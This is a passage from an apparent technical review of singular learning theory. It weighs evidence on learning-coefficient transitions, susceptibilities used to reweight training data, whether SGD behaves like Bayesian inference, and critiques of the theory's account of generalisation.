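The results fit less well with the stricter rule that each transition should lower the loss, or here the regret, by less per unit of LLC than the one before. The regret falls by about 0.0014 per unit at the first transition and 0.0018 at the second. With these values and equal constants, the posterior would move straight from phase 1 to phase 3 at about 5,000 episodes, and phase 2 would never dominate. Phase 2's mean LLC would have to be below about 110 for the first rate to exceed the second. Elliott and colleagues compared the same two rates in 23 runs to check that the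 LLC was not simply a linear function of regret, and found a clear difference (p ≈ 0.0001). The sign they report, in the convention of their plot, is consistent with the second rate being larger, contrary to the rule.

The sequence of phases also depended on the settings. Elliott and colleagues chose their main settings because these produced two transitions in the largest share of runs. When they raised the discount rate to 0.99, so that delayed rewards lost less value, the mouse skipped phase 2. Skipping a phase is compatible with the theory, but nobody had calculated which settings should cause it.

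The paper gives an equation for when the mouse enters phase 2. The number of training steps is about −180 + 688s + 15.1/(1 − γ), where s is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and γ is the discount rate. Its errors are at most 9.1%, but the coefficients were fitted to the training runs, not derived from the theory. By the paper's reasoning, a larger s increases the incentive to leave phase 1, which should make the transition happen earlier, but in the fitted equation, raising s by 10 percentage points delays it by about 69 steps. The theory's formula could allow this delay if the gap in LLC between the phases also grew with s, but the phase averages are only for s = 0.6, so they can't show whether it did.

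In every run, the LLC estimate also fell gradually during phase 3, while the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The leading terms of the formula do not predict this fall or the late falls in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer.

The rise in the LLC is close to an announced prediction, because it follows from the 2023 antecedent hypothesis if the constants are small. But that hypothesis concerned loss, and the version for regret is a derived prediction. It was also a fairly safe prediction, because most complexity measures would rise as an agent goes from acting randomly to taking a different route for every arrangement.

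### How influence should change during training

The other three studies concern susceptibilities, which measure how a network responds to a small change in its data. Suppose that L is the average loss, and a researcher shifts a small fraction h of the total weight onto one example with loss ℓ. The new loss is (1 − h)·L + h·ℓ. The posterior near the trained network shifts slightly, and so does the average over it of any quantity φ that depends on the parameters. The susceptibility of φ is the rate at which this average changes with h, divided by nβ. It equals

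χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is over parameters sampled near the network. For instance, if φ tends to be high at the parameters where this example's loss is low compared with the average, giving the example more weight raises the average of φ. The sampler that estimates the LLC can also estimate this covariance, so nobody has to retrain the network.

Lee and colleagues used a closely related measure, in which φ is the loss on a second example. The influence of example i on example j is −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ). A negative value means that more training on i would lower the loss on j. The classical method for calculating influence requires inverting the Hessian, which is impossible when some of its eigenvalues are zero. The classical method also assigns each pair of examples a single fixed value.

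Lee and colleagues derived their prediction by considering a posterior divided between two regions. The covariance between the losses on two examples, i and j, is then the average covariance within the regions plus π(1 − π)·Δᵢ·Δⱼ, where π is one region's share of the posterior and Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences between the regions in average loss on each example. The second term is largest when π is one half.

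For example, suppose the covariance within each region is 0.005, and that moving to the new region lowers the loss on i by 0.4 but raises the loss on j by 0.2. When the old region holds 99% of the posterior, the influence of i on j is about −0.004, so i helps slightly with j. When the posterior is evenly split, the difference between regions contributes −0.02 to the covariance, so the influence is +0.015 and i makes the loss on j worse. Influence can therefore change sign at a transition, and it may peak there. But neither change has to happen under the derivation, so a pair of examples whose influence never changed sign would not refute it.

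### Dogs, sparrows and induction heads

Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The dog's influence on the sparrow changed as expected. Training on the dog helped with the sparrow while the network was learning what animals have in common, and hurt while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. The influence peaked when the network began to make each new distinction.

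They checked these estimates by retraining the network without the dog and recording how the loss on each other example changed over time. The pattern was similar to the estimates. But for the main comparison they used the sampler settings that best matched the retraining, which partly explains why the match was so close. In a better check, they removed an example only for short periods. Removing it did the most damage when its estimated influence was highest.

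These results show that influence changes during training, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed explanation of those changes. The sampler's localisation strength was 5,000, which on its own would limit each weight to a typical deviation of about 0.014. A sampler held so close to one point is unlikely to visit two separate regions, so the measured peaks probably do not come from a posterior split between two such regions. Lee and colleagues obtained the same pattern analytically, from how strongly the network has learned each distinction at a given time. Earlier work on linear networks had solved for those strengths exactly, so someone could have derived the changes in influence without the free energy formula.

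In the Pythia language models, the measured influence among tokens that continue a repeated sequence began to grow at about step 128 and peaked at about step 30,000. Curt Tigges and colleagues had reported a similar course for the induction circuit in 2024, so the match in timing fits a result that was already known and does not count as an advance prediction. The influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training and harmful later, a change of sign that the derivation allows.

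The most useful language-model result came from a small network that Lee and colleagues trained themselves, giving repeated sequences extra weight for part of the run. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when it was applied as the circuit was starting to form than when it was applied earlier. The general claim that the influence of training data changes during training, together with the timing experiments, counts as a derived prediction.

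### Running the calculation backwards

Much of the evidence in earlier studies consists of two curves that change at about the same time. A stricter test is to change the data, keep everything else the same, and predict which way the result will move. The general progress of training then cannot explain a difference between the two sets of runs, and the experimenter cannot search the results for a matching event. But a correct prediction supports the theory only to the extent that people without the theory would have expected something else.

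Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, proposed using susceptibilities to work out how to reweight training data so that a network's properties change in a desired way. They put the susceptibilities in a table, χ, with a row for each property of the network and a column for each piece of training data. A small change dh in the weights of the data should then change the properties by dμ = χ·dh. They pick the dμ they want and solve for the smallest dh that produces it.

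Suppose three samples have susceptibilities of 2, 0 and 1 for property A and 0, 2 and 1 for property B. The smallest change that lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1 is to reduce the first sample's weight by 0.5 and increase the second's by 0.5. The third sample's weight stays the same because that sample affects both properties equally.

When the table covers many properties and millions of tokens, a singular value decomposition simplifies the problem by pairing patterns in the data with patterns in the network. Strengthening one member of a pair changes the other in proportion. Garrett Baker and colleagues had shown in 2025 that the second-strongest pair in the two-layer language model links repeated sequences to the induction circuit. Changing the weight of the tokens that score strongly on that data pattern should therefore promote or suppress the circuit.

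Wang and Murfet calculated a score for each token from its susceptibilities in the model's 16 attention heads. They then trained new models in which the highest-scoring tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each weighting.

Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weighting of zero, and they formed earlier and worked more strongly with weightings of two and four. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weighting of four often had three. The intervention was not perfectly selective, because suppressing the tokens also somewhat changed how the models responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

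These results all went in the predicted direction, but the prediction was unsurprising. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so a network that isn't rewarded for continuing them is unlikely to form any. Someone who knew only Olsson and colleagues' findings could have predicted the same result. To show that susceptibilities add something, researchers would have to compare these tokens with tokens chosen by a simple text search for repeated sequences, and none of the four weightings makes that comparison. The susceptibilities also came from a network that had already been trained, so this version of the method requires training the model once to learn how to train it differently.

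In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet chose the data without using susceptibilities. They used a two-dimensional map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, where long runs of spaces form a "fin". When they removed such runs from the training data, the fin lost its shape. They then guessed that adding long runs of closing curly brackets would produce a new fin, and it did. The second result is more interesting because they predicted a new structure. However, they drew the new map from data that contained the added runs, so the new fin may partly reflect the change in the data rather than a change in the network.

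### Choosing between two algorithms

In a harder test, published in 2025, Victoria Li and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether the brackets in a sequence were correctly nested. They left out of the training data every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was wrongly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by comparing the two counts (the Equal-Count rule). Accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule the network learned, because it is close to 1 for Nested and close to 0 for Equal-Count.

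When two solutions have the same loss, the leading terms of the free energy formula favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to raise the LLC of the unwanted rule. They looked for training samples with very different susceptibilities in the two kinds of network and found two types:

- **Almost nested:** a correct sequence followed by two extra closing brackets. These samples had high susceptibility in Nested networks, so adding more of them should favour Equal-Count.
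- **Almost equal:** a sequence with two brackets too many of one kind, in which closing brackets mostly run ahead of opening ones. These had high susceptibility in Equal-Count networks, so adding more should favour Nested.

They generated more samples of each type, measured the LLC of 15 existing networks on the modified data, and trained 100 new networks on each data set.

| Training data | Expected change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
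|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested samples | Rises for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal samples | Rises for Equal-Count | Fell for both, and much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The first intervention changed the LLC as intended, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The second also moved the networks in the intended direction, but by making Nested simpler, when it was meant to make Equal-Count more complex. This result still agrees with the free energy formula, because only the difference between the LLCs matters. But the calculation used to select the samples gave the wrong sign for the change in LLC. The evidence for the second shift is also weaker than for the first, because the shift is smaller and the 100 networks come from only ten random seeds, each combined with ten orderings of the data.

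Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes very small ones. The definition of susceptibility may also be a problem. In a valley with loss w², for example, moving a tenth of the weight to a sample whose loss is 3w² makes the loss 1.2w², which still has an LLC of 1/2. But the posterior is now narrower, so the average of the original loss, multiplied by nβ, falls from 0.5 to about 0.42, and the susceptibility is negative. The susceptibility averages the original loss over the new posterior, whereas the LLC on the new data uses the new loss, so the two can disagree even when the change in the data is tiny.

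The formula also predicts a much stronger preference than the networks showed. For two solutions with equal loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one are n to the power of the difference in LLC, ignoring lower-order terms. With a million examples and a difference of 1, the odds are a million to one. Networks trained on the original data mostly learned Equal-Count but sometimes learned Nested. The theory helped to predict which way the proportions would move, but not the proportions themselves.

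Someone could perhaps have guessed the directions from the samples. An almost-nested sequence goes wrong only at the very end, so it favors careful counting. An almost-equal sequence has nearly the right counts but spends much of its length in an impossible order, so it favors attention to nesting. But the susceptibilities identified both types from the training data, and the prediction about the first type covered the LLCs of two solutions as well as the outcome of retraining. That is the strongest derived prediction in these studies. The prediction about the second type failed, which shows that the method can be wrong.

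### Predictions about physical data

Hitchcock and colleagues mainly extend susceptibilities to a new kind of change, in which they vary a physical quantity that controls the data instead of giving more weight to particular examples. They also test a prediction in their percolation experiment, which involves connected paths on grids, by retraining the transformer.

The transformer had about 15 million parameters and was trained on 16 × 16 grids with densities between 0.35 and 0.6. The overall susceptibility did not help in choosing grids. It was negative below a density of about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it, and it shrank towards zero as the model adapted to the whole range. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the contribution of critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the model has already seen. This contribution was positive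 at every density and larger at lower densities throughout training. They took this to mean that the path rule is easier to learn at low density.

To test this, they retrained the model on data weighted towards low or high densities. They gave each version half of a grid to complete and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. They tested every version on the same mixture of densities, so the low-density models did not have an easier test. As predicted, models learned faster when trained on lower densities and more slowly when trained on higher ones.

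Unlike the induction experiment, this one compared the susceptibility with simpler measures. The ordinary loss did not change consistently with density, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to use. A third measure, which does not involve the posterior, compares the direction of the gradient on a given density with the direction that improves critical sites. It did nearly as well as the susceptibility and ordered the densities consistently, but it separated them less cleanly and changed sign twice while the model was learning the rule. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how much their results depend on the sampler's settings.

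In their other experiment, a transformer learned to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles. They calculated how its attention heads would respond to data with stronger collisions. This susceptibility changed from positive to negative as the model's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly, while the susceptibility of the whole model showed no such signal. They did not retrain the model on different data, so the experiment shows only that the two curves match and that the tool can track a known ability. The percolation result, by contrast, is a derived prediction. It supports using susceptibilities to choose data, but provides little evidence about the free energy formula because it involves no transition between regions and no comparison of LLCs.

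### Independence and registration

None of the four studies is an outside replication. Wang and Murfet were both at Timaeus, as were four of the five people who wrote the reinforcement learning paper. Hoogland conceived and led the study of influence. Hitchcock did the work on physical data at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, but he had already written the sampling benchmark with Hoogland and has since joined Resolution.

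An outside group could use several of these results to make predictions and publish them before testing. This would take modest compute because the networks are small. For the bracket task, the group could measure susceptibilities on the original data, choose a new mixture of samples, and publish whether it expects each LLC to rise or fall and what share of networks it expects to be Nested, all before training any. For the mouse-and-cheese task, it could measure the LLC and regret of each phase under every setting, then publish which settings should make the mouse skip phase 2 before looking at any training curves.

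## Does a theory of Bayesian inference apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

The free energy formula is a theorem about a Bayesian posterior, but most experiments so far concern networks trained by SGD. Levine notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. Even perfect LLC measurements would not close this gap, because SGD's path depends on the starting weights, the step size and the random choice of batches, none of which appear in the formula.

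### The reply that both have a common cause

Hoogland and his co-authors had already answered this objection in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, saying that the two kinds of transition "have a common cause", the geometry of the loss landscape.

That is a reason to expect some resemblance, but a common cause doesn't guarantee the same order or timing, as a two-layer linear network shows. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses a known exact solution for such networks when training has no noise. Each pattern in the data has a strength s, and the strength the network has learned so far, w, grows at the rate 2(s − w)w. If w starts at a small value w₀, it reaches half of s after a time of log(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s).

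Suppose a network is learning two patterns, with strengths 2 and 1. If the starting weight w₀ is 0.001 for both, the network half-learns the stronger pattern at time 1.9 and the weaker one at 3.5. But if w₀ for the stronger pattern is 10⁻⁸, the network half-learns it at 4.8, after the weaker one, even though the loss landscape is the same. A posterior has no starting weights. If the prior is the same for both patterns, the posterior will favour the stronger one first, because learning that pattern lowers the loss four times as much.

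An earlier example is the toy model of superposition, where the posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons but SGD never made that transition.

### What plays the part of n?

The formula gives the timing of transitions as a number of examples, n, so anyone applying it to a training run has to decide what n is. That choice determines how much a difference in LLC matters. Suppose one region has a loss 0.001 lower than another and an LLC 100 higher. When n is one billion, the loss difference contributes 1,000,000 to the free energy and the LLC difference only about 2,100. The posterior would have moved to the lower-loss region at about 1.4 million examples. At one billion examples, an LLC difference of 100 matters only if the losses differ by about two millionths or less.

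Elliott and colleagues suggested using the number of examples the optimiser has used as the sample size. This fails badly for Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which entered its second stage at step 900, after training on about 92 million tokens. Its loss fell by 1.22 during that stage. If each token counts as an example, the leading terms predict a transition there only if the LLC rises by about 6 million. But the model has about 3 million parameters, so its LLC cannot exceed about 1.5 million. Dividing the stage into many smaller transitions doesn't help, because the required rises would add up to at least as much. The LLC's estimated rise was 22.5, which would put the transition at about 80 tokens.

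So either SGD reached the new region long after the posterior would have, or n has to mean something else. One alternative comes from physics. *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) treats the number of examples as the counterpart of inverse temperature, so more data corresponds to a colder system. In SGD, the randomness of the batches acts somewhat like heat. *Learning Capacity* (2023) takes the temperature to be η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Cullen and colleagues make it proportional to η/(nB), where n is the size of the training set, so the two accounts differ on whether temperature depends on that size.

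In the simplest case, the gradient noise from each example has unit variance in every direction and does not depend on w. SGD with small steps then settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−(2B/η)·L(w)), so 2B/η takes the place of nβ. With a batch size B of 100 and a learning rate η of 0.001, 2B/η equals 200,000 at every step.

| Possible counterpart of n | During training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
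| Examples processed | grows at every step | the posterior can move long before SGD does |
| Size of the training set | stays fixed | growing n cannot cause a transition |
| Batch size divided by learning rate | stays fixed unless the settings change | a transition would need a change of settings, such as a lower learning rate |

Researchers can still use the formula to predict that the loss falls and the LLC rises, since this prediction doesn't depend on the exact value of n. But the prediction does require something that acts like a growing n, and two of the three candidates usually don't grow.

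### Kosoy's two missing pieces

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, reviewed the agenda in a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. She considered the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but thought singular learning theory lacked two important pieces.

The first is a link between ideal Bayesian inference and an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. Exact inference is intractable for large models. Kosoy suggested extending the theory to SGD, or to a sampling method that approaches the posterior given enough time. The learning coefficient governs how much data a Bayesian learner needs, and she wondered whether some other geometric quantity might govern how long such a sampler takes to converge. Such a result would give predictions measured in steps instead of examples.

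Even if SGD were a perfect Bayesian learner, the theory would still not explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. Watanabe's theorems also cover Lau and colleagues' artificial model, in which a random lookup table has a lower LLC than a simple function. Kosoy suggested looking for a property shared by successful architectures, or for a proof that their learning coefficients agree with some independently justified measure of simplicity.

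### Too many parameters and almost-singular losses

Dmitry Vaintrob, who had measured learning coefficients for modular addition with Nina Panickssery, doubts that the formula describes even Bayesian learning in realistic networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the formula becomes exact for any fixed network as n goes to infinity, but objects that the necessary n may be absurdly large. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He admits that this argument is weak by itself, because many physical systems behave well long before the worst-case guarantees apply.

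He also argues that singularities in real networks are only approximate, whereas the theorem needs exact ones. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two 10 × 10 matrices, the lowest LLC is 37.5 if the correct output is always zero. If the correct output is the input times 0.01, or times any smaller positive number, the LLC is 50. But with unit noise in the outputs, 0.01 can barely be distinguished from zero until n is well above 1/0.01², or 10,000. Below that, 37.5 may be a better guide than 50, the value that is correct in the limit.

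Vaintrob argues that real weight matrices have no clear gap between strong and negligible patterns. With such a gap, one could treat the negligible patterns as zero and use the resulting LLC over a wide range of n. Instead, the strengths roughly follow a power law, with the i-th strongest proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.5 and the first strength is 1, the i-th pattern becomes detectable at around i examples. With 1,000 examples, the 1,000th pattern is at the edge of detection and its neighbours are almost equally strong, so no clear cutoff separates the patterns to keep from those to treat as zero. The edge moves to the 2,000th pattern with 2,000 examples.

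He concludes that treating the weaker patterns as zero gives the wrong free energy at leading order, even for a Bayesian learner. He omits most of the calculation and acknowledges that it is open to question how well this simple model represents a trained network.

His other example is modular addition. In one analysis of very wide networks, each hidden unit's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the network gets the right answer by averaging over many units. The leading part of the free energy then comes from the number of units and the shape of that distribution, not from the neighbourhood of a singularity. The corresponding coefficient need not be a rational number, whereas every exact LLC is rational.

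If the formula's accuracy at a few hundred examples in the toy model holds up, it is some evidence against the worst case. But that model has 18 parameters, and Vaintrob is concerned about models with millions. A more relevant test would be to estimate the LLC of one trained network at many values of nβ. If the limiting formula applies, the estimate should stay nearly constant over a wide range. Vaintrob believes the estimate doesn't do so in the cases of interest, but he presented no measurements.

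He still praised the work on susceptibilities and on attention heads, but argued that it relies on general links between statistics and thermodynamics and would make just as much sense if singularities played no special role. If he is right, successes such as choosing better training grids for the percolation model support those general links but do not confirm Watanabe's formula.

### Using the posterior only to measure

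Hitchcock and colleagues avoid the objection about SGD by not assuming that SGD behaves like a posterior. They take the weights SGD has reached at a checkpoint as given, build a local Bayesian model around them, and use a sampler to describe the nearby region of weight space. The experimenter chooses nβ and the width of the prior, so n doesn't have to correspond to anything in training.

Apart from the estimation errors discussed earlier, this is a sound basis for measurement, and it is enough for many uses of the LLC and susceptibilities, such as comparing attention heads or deciding which data to add. Hitchcock and colleagues cite the tests on deep linear networks and several studies of transformers as support, and these suggest that the local measurements carry useful information.

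However, the local models don't provide a theory of stages. The free energy formula compares two regions under a single posterior, but each checkpoint has its own prior and therefore its own posterior. If the LLC is 10 at step 1,000 and 30 at step 2,000, both values may be correct for their neighbourhoods, but no theorem implies that the network had to move from the first neighbourhood to the second, or when. Predicting that requires a further assumption, such as Chen and colleagues' hypothesis that every SGD transition has a Bayesian counterpart.

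### How noise acts near degenerate points

Another reply is that SGD may be drawn to degenerate points by its own dynamics. *My impression of singular learning theory*, an online comment, accepts that SGD would favour broad basins but finds no mechanism that would attract it to singular points. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) provides such a mechanism for an idealised version of SGD.

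Larsson studies a process that follows the gradient while receiving random pushes of equal strength in every direction. For example, let the loss be w₁⁴w₂², which is zero on both axes. Near a typical point on the w₁-axis, the loss is quadratic in w₂, so the LLC is 1/2. Near a typical point on the w₂-axis, the loss is quartic in w₁, so the LLC is 1/4. If the process starts on the w₁-axis, the random pushes keep moving it slightly off the axis. On either side, the gradient pushes it back and also moves w₁ a little closer to zero. For small learning rates, the average pull on w₁ is about 2/w₁ in suitable units of time, which is 2 at w₁ = 1 and 20 at w₁ = 0.1. The process eventually reaches the w₂-axis, where the LLC is lower, and stays there.

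For general analytic losses, he shows that certain mathematical expressions describing the process converge to those of a process that moves towards ever lower LLCs. He has not yet proved that the process itself converges. The result requires a loss without the kinks that ReLU units introduce.

In Larsson's setting, this pull lowers the LLC while the loss stays at its minimum, whereas a Bayesian transition caused by more data lowers the loss and raises the LLC, at leading order. His mechanism is therefore a possible explanation for the late stages in which Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer became simpler with little change in loss. It would explain those stages after the fact rather than predict them, because they were already known, and it does not explain the earlier stages. Larsson also points out that his limit concerns a small learning rate and a fixed training set, whereas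 Watanabe's concerns a growing number of examples, and that nobody has rigorously connected the two.

The noise in real SGD is stronger in some directions than in others. It comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and it can vanish at degenerate points. In the network a·b·x, when the correct answer is always zero, every example has a zero gradient at a = 1.5, b = 0, so SGD stops there whatever the batch. A sampler that adds its own noise would keep moving along the line b = 0 and tend towards the point where a and b are both zero.

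If the training answers contain random errors, SGD keeps moving too. The errors push b up and down, and whenever b is not zero, the average gradient moves a towards zero. But the pushes on b are proportional to a, so they weaken as the network approaches the centre.

Corlouer and colleagues found a similar contrast in deep linear networks, under simplifying assumptions about how the layers line up. When the training answers contain no errors, SGD's final distribution for each pattern collapses to a single point, as it does for training without noise. With errors, the distribution resembles the Boltzmann distribution, which has the same exponential form as a posterior. SGD's noise slowed the learning of patterns but did not change the order in which they were learned. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 agenda.

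They also cite earlier research in which SGD slowed down along degenerate directions and could get stuck there, unlike a Bayesian learner. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a June 2024 post, studied this effect in toy landscapes with few parameters. An observer could easily mistake such sticking for a Bayesian preference, since both leave networks at degenerate points. A posterior favours those points because they have more good parameters around them, whereas SGD may stay because its noise has died away.

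*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports that, in larger networks, gradient noise often draws SGD towards simpler subnetworks, in which some units vanish or duplicate others. This is evidence that the attraction exists outside toy models. The explanation again relies on the structure of the noise and doesn't require a posterior.

### How close is SGD to a Bayesian sampler?

A stronger reply would be that SGD does sample from something like the posterior. Joar Skalse criticises the theory on other grounds in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, but he does not share the objection about SGD, because he thinks Bayesian learning is a reasonable approximation to it. He had helped to test this with Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with the probability that Bayesian inference assigns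 to it. They concluded that SGD comes close to being a Bayesian sampler.

That result concerns the functions networks compute at the end of training on a fixed data set. It makes the theory more relevant to which solutions SGD finds, but two learners can reach the same function through different stages. Skalse can therefore reasonably accept the Bayesian approximation for generalisation but not for the order or timing of transitions.

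Mathematical results linking SGD to a posterior depend heavily on their assumptions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune a constant learning rate so that SGD's long-run distribution comes close to the posterior, with linear and logistic regression as examples. The derivation treats the loss as quadratic near its minimum, but this approximation fails at the degenerate minima that singular learning theory is about. Cullen and colleagues also describe SGD as a sampler, but their result holds only if the gradient noise varies slowly with the weights and is the same in every direction.

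*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses an exactly solved model to reach the opposite conclusion. In that model, SGD ends up confined to a one-dimensional set, while the posterior spreads over the whole space. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore infinite. This is a strict test, since the divergence is also infinite between a single point and a very narrow Gaussian centred on it, even though the two are nearly the same for most purposes. But the result rules out treating SGD's final weights as ordinary posterior samples in that model.

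*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to bring the LLC into a theory of SGD. It compares late training to diffusion through a porous material, where a particle spreads more slowly than in open space. Under its assumptions, SGD's long-run distribution within a region is the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature (a tempered posterior), and that temperature depends on the region's LLC.

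To test this, they trained many identical networks on a small artificial classification task and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did. After they applied their correction, the two distributions agreed closely. However, the correction includes a length scale that they chose by comparing the predicted and observed SGD distributions, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the derived prediction than it would be without a fitted parameter.

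Their other tests are weaker evidence about the LLC than they seem. In the theory, the distance the weights travel grows like t^a, where t is training time, a = d/(2λ), and d describes how fast SGD spreads through a region. In a language model with about a million parameters, a was 0.33 and the curve fitted very well. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d from the same fit, so the curve would have fitted equally well with any other positive value for λ. They also confirmed a prediction that d never exceeds λ. When d is calculated this way, that prediction is equivalent to a being at most 1/2, which means that the weights spread no faster than in an ordinary random walk.

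The abstract of the 2026 conference version limits the result to plain SGD and to a steady distribution "if it exists". Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that the theory does not fully cover Adam, an adaptive optimiser that many researchers use for transformers. The derivation also assumes that the LLC is roughly constant within the region, which they expect to hold away from phase transitions. The result could therefore describe how SGD spreads out between transitions, but it cannot be used to predict when a network will leave a region or which region it will enter next.

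## Does the theory explain why neural networks generalise?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, posted in November 2023, Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on data outside their training set. Several popular introductions had suggested that it did. His main objection would apply even if SGD were a perfect Bayesian learner.

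### Skalse's argument

His example of the puzzle is a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 images and then recognises new ones well. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points would have about 450,000 spare degrees of freedom, so we would expect it to predict badly between the points. A reader objected that polynomial regression often improves as terms of very high degree are added, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The network could also predict badly on new images. A network can often fit the training images with their correct labels and the test images with random labels at the same time. Some settings of its weights therefore fit the training images but are useless on new ones, yet ordinary training does not find them.

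Skalse reasons from there as follows:

1. To explain how a learner generalises, one has to explain its inductive bias, which is its tendency to choose some of the functions that fit the training data over others.
2. In a Bayesian learner, the inductive bias depends on the prior over parameters and on the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts from both.
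4. So the theory cannot explain generalisation.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. One commenter pointed out that the learning coefficient is calculated from the parameter-function map, so the theory does take the map into account. But the theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, whether or not it leads to good predictions. If premise 3 means only that the theory doesn't identify which maps lead to good predictions, it is true, and the conclusion follows for any explanation that uses the theorems alone.

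### The polynomial

To show that the theorems also cover bad learners, Skalse gives a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives an example with one data point, (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant 1 is the simplest, but Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest local learning coefficient (LLC), because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. If so, the learner would prefer the most complex of the five. His original version used the point (0, 0) and had the parameters the other way round, and he corrected it after readers caught both mistakes.

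The example still has a flaw, because the functions 1 and x⁴ have the same LLC if the inputs are spread over an interval and the loss is the squared error. Whichever function is true, the model has to match five coefficients, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC, for a total of 5/2. Even a coefficient that is a product and has to be zero adds 1/2, just as the loss w₁²w₂² has an LLC of 1/2. Only the multiplicity differs between the two functions (7 for the constant, 11 for x⁴). If every input is x = 1 instead, the LLC is 1/2 at every solution. Murfet said in his reply that he had not worked out which LLC was lower.

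The learner does prefer x⁴, but because of volume at ordinary scales, not the LLC. If the parameters are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the coefficient of x⁴ is within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. The constant term is a product of five parameters, so it is within 0.1 of zero about 60% of the time. Among the parameter settings that fit the data point, those close to x⁴ are therefore much more common than those close to the constant 1.

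The smaller model f(x) = u³ + v·x⁴, again with inputs spread over an interval, supports Skalse's claim about the LLC itself. If the true function is x⁴, the best parameters are u = 0 and v = 1, where the loss grows like the sixth power of u and the square of v − 1, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, the loss is quadratic in both directions and λ = 1. The more complex function, x⁴, therefore has the lower LLC. The lookup table that Lau and colleagues built into a model is another such case, so Skalse's general claim still holds despite the flaw in his example.

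### Two questions about generalisation

Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, given that classical criteria penalise every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He did not defend the theory as an explanation of everything Skalse asked about.

The theory's answer to the first question follows from the free energy formula. The free energy of the whole parameter space is minus the logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to all n examples, so adding one more example raises it by the learner's loss on that example. The free energy is about n·L₀ + λ·log n, where L₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach. This rises by about L₀ + λ/n when n rises by one, so the expected loss on new data is about L₀ + λ/n. Levine gives a theorem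 that the excess over L₀ is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

In the earlier network of two 10 × 10 matrices whose correct output is zero, λ is 37.5. With 10,000 examples, the network's expected excess loss is 0.00375, compared with 0.01 for a regular model that also has 200 parameters. Extra parameters add little to the error if most of them are redundant near the solution.

Murfet's own formula concerns a learner more like a trained network, one that draws a single w from the posterior and uses it for every prediction. Its expected loss on new data is approximately

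L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where ν is the singular fluctuation. To calculate ν, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one training example and find its variance across the posterior. Add up these variances over all n examples and average the total over possible data sets. Half of the result approaches ν as n grows. In a regular model with d parameters, ν and λ are both d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess loss of the full Bayesian average.

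If the digit network were regular, λ + ν would be 500,000, and the formula would give an excess loss of 10 with 50,000 images. Guessing at random among the ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. For the excess to fall to 0.1, λ + ν would have to be 5,000, or 1% of the regular value. The theory allows a value this low, but there is no theorem that a network trained on digits will reach it.

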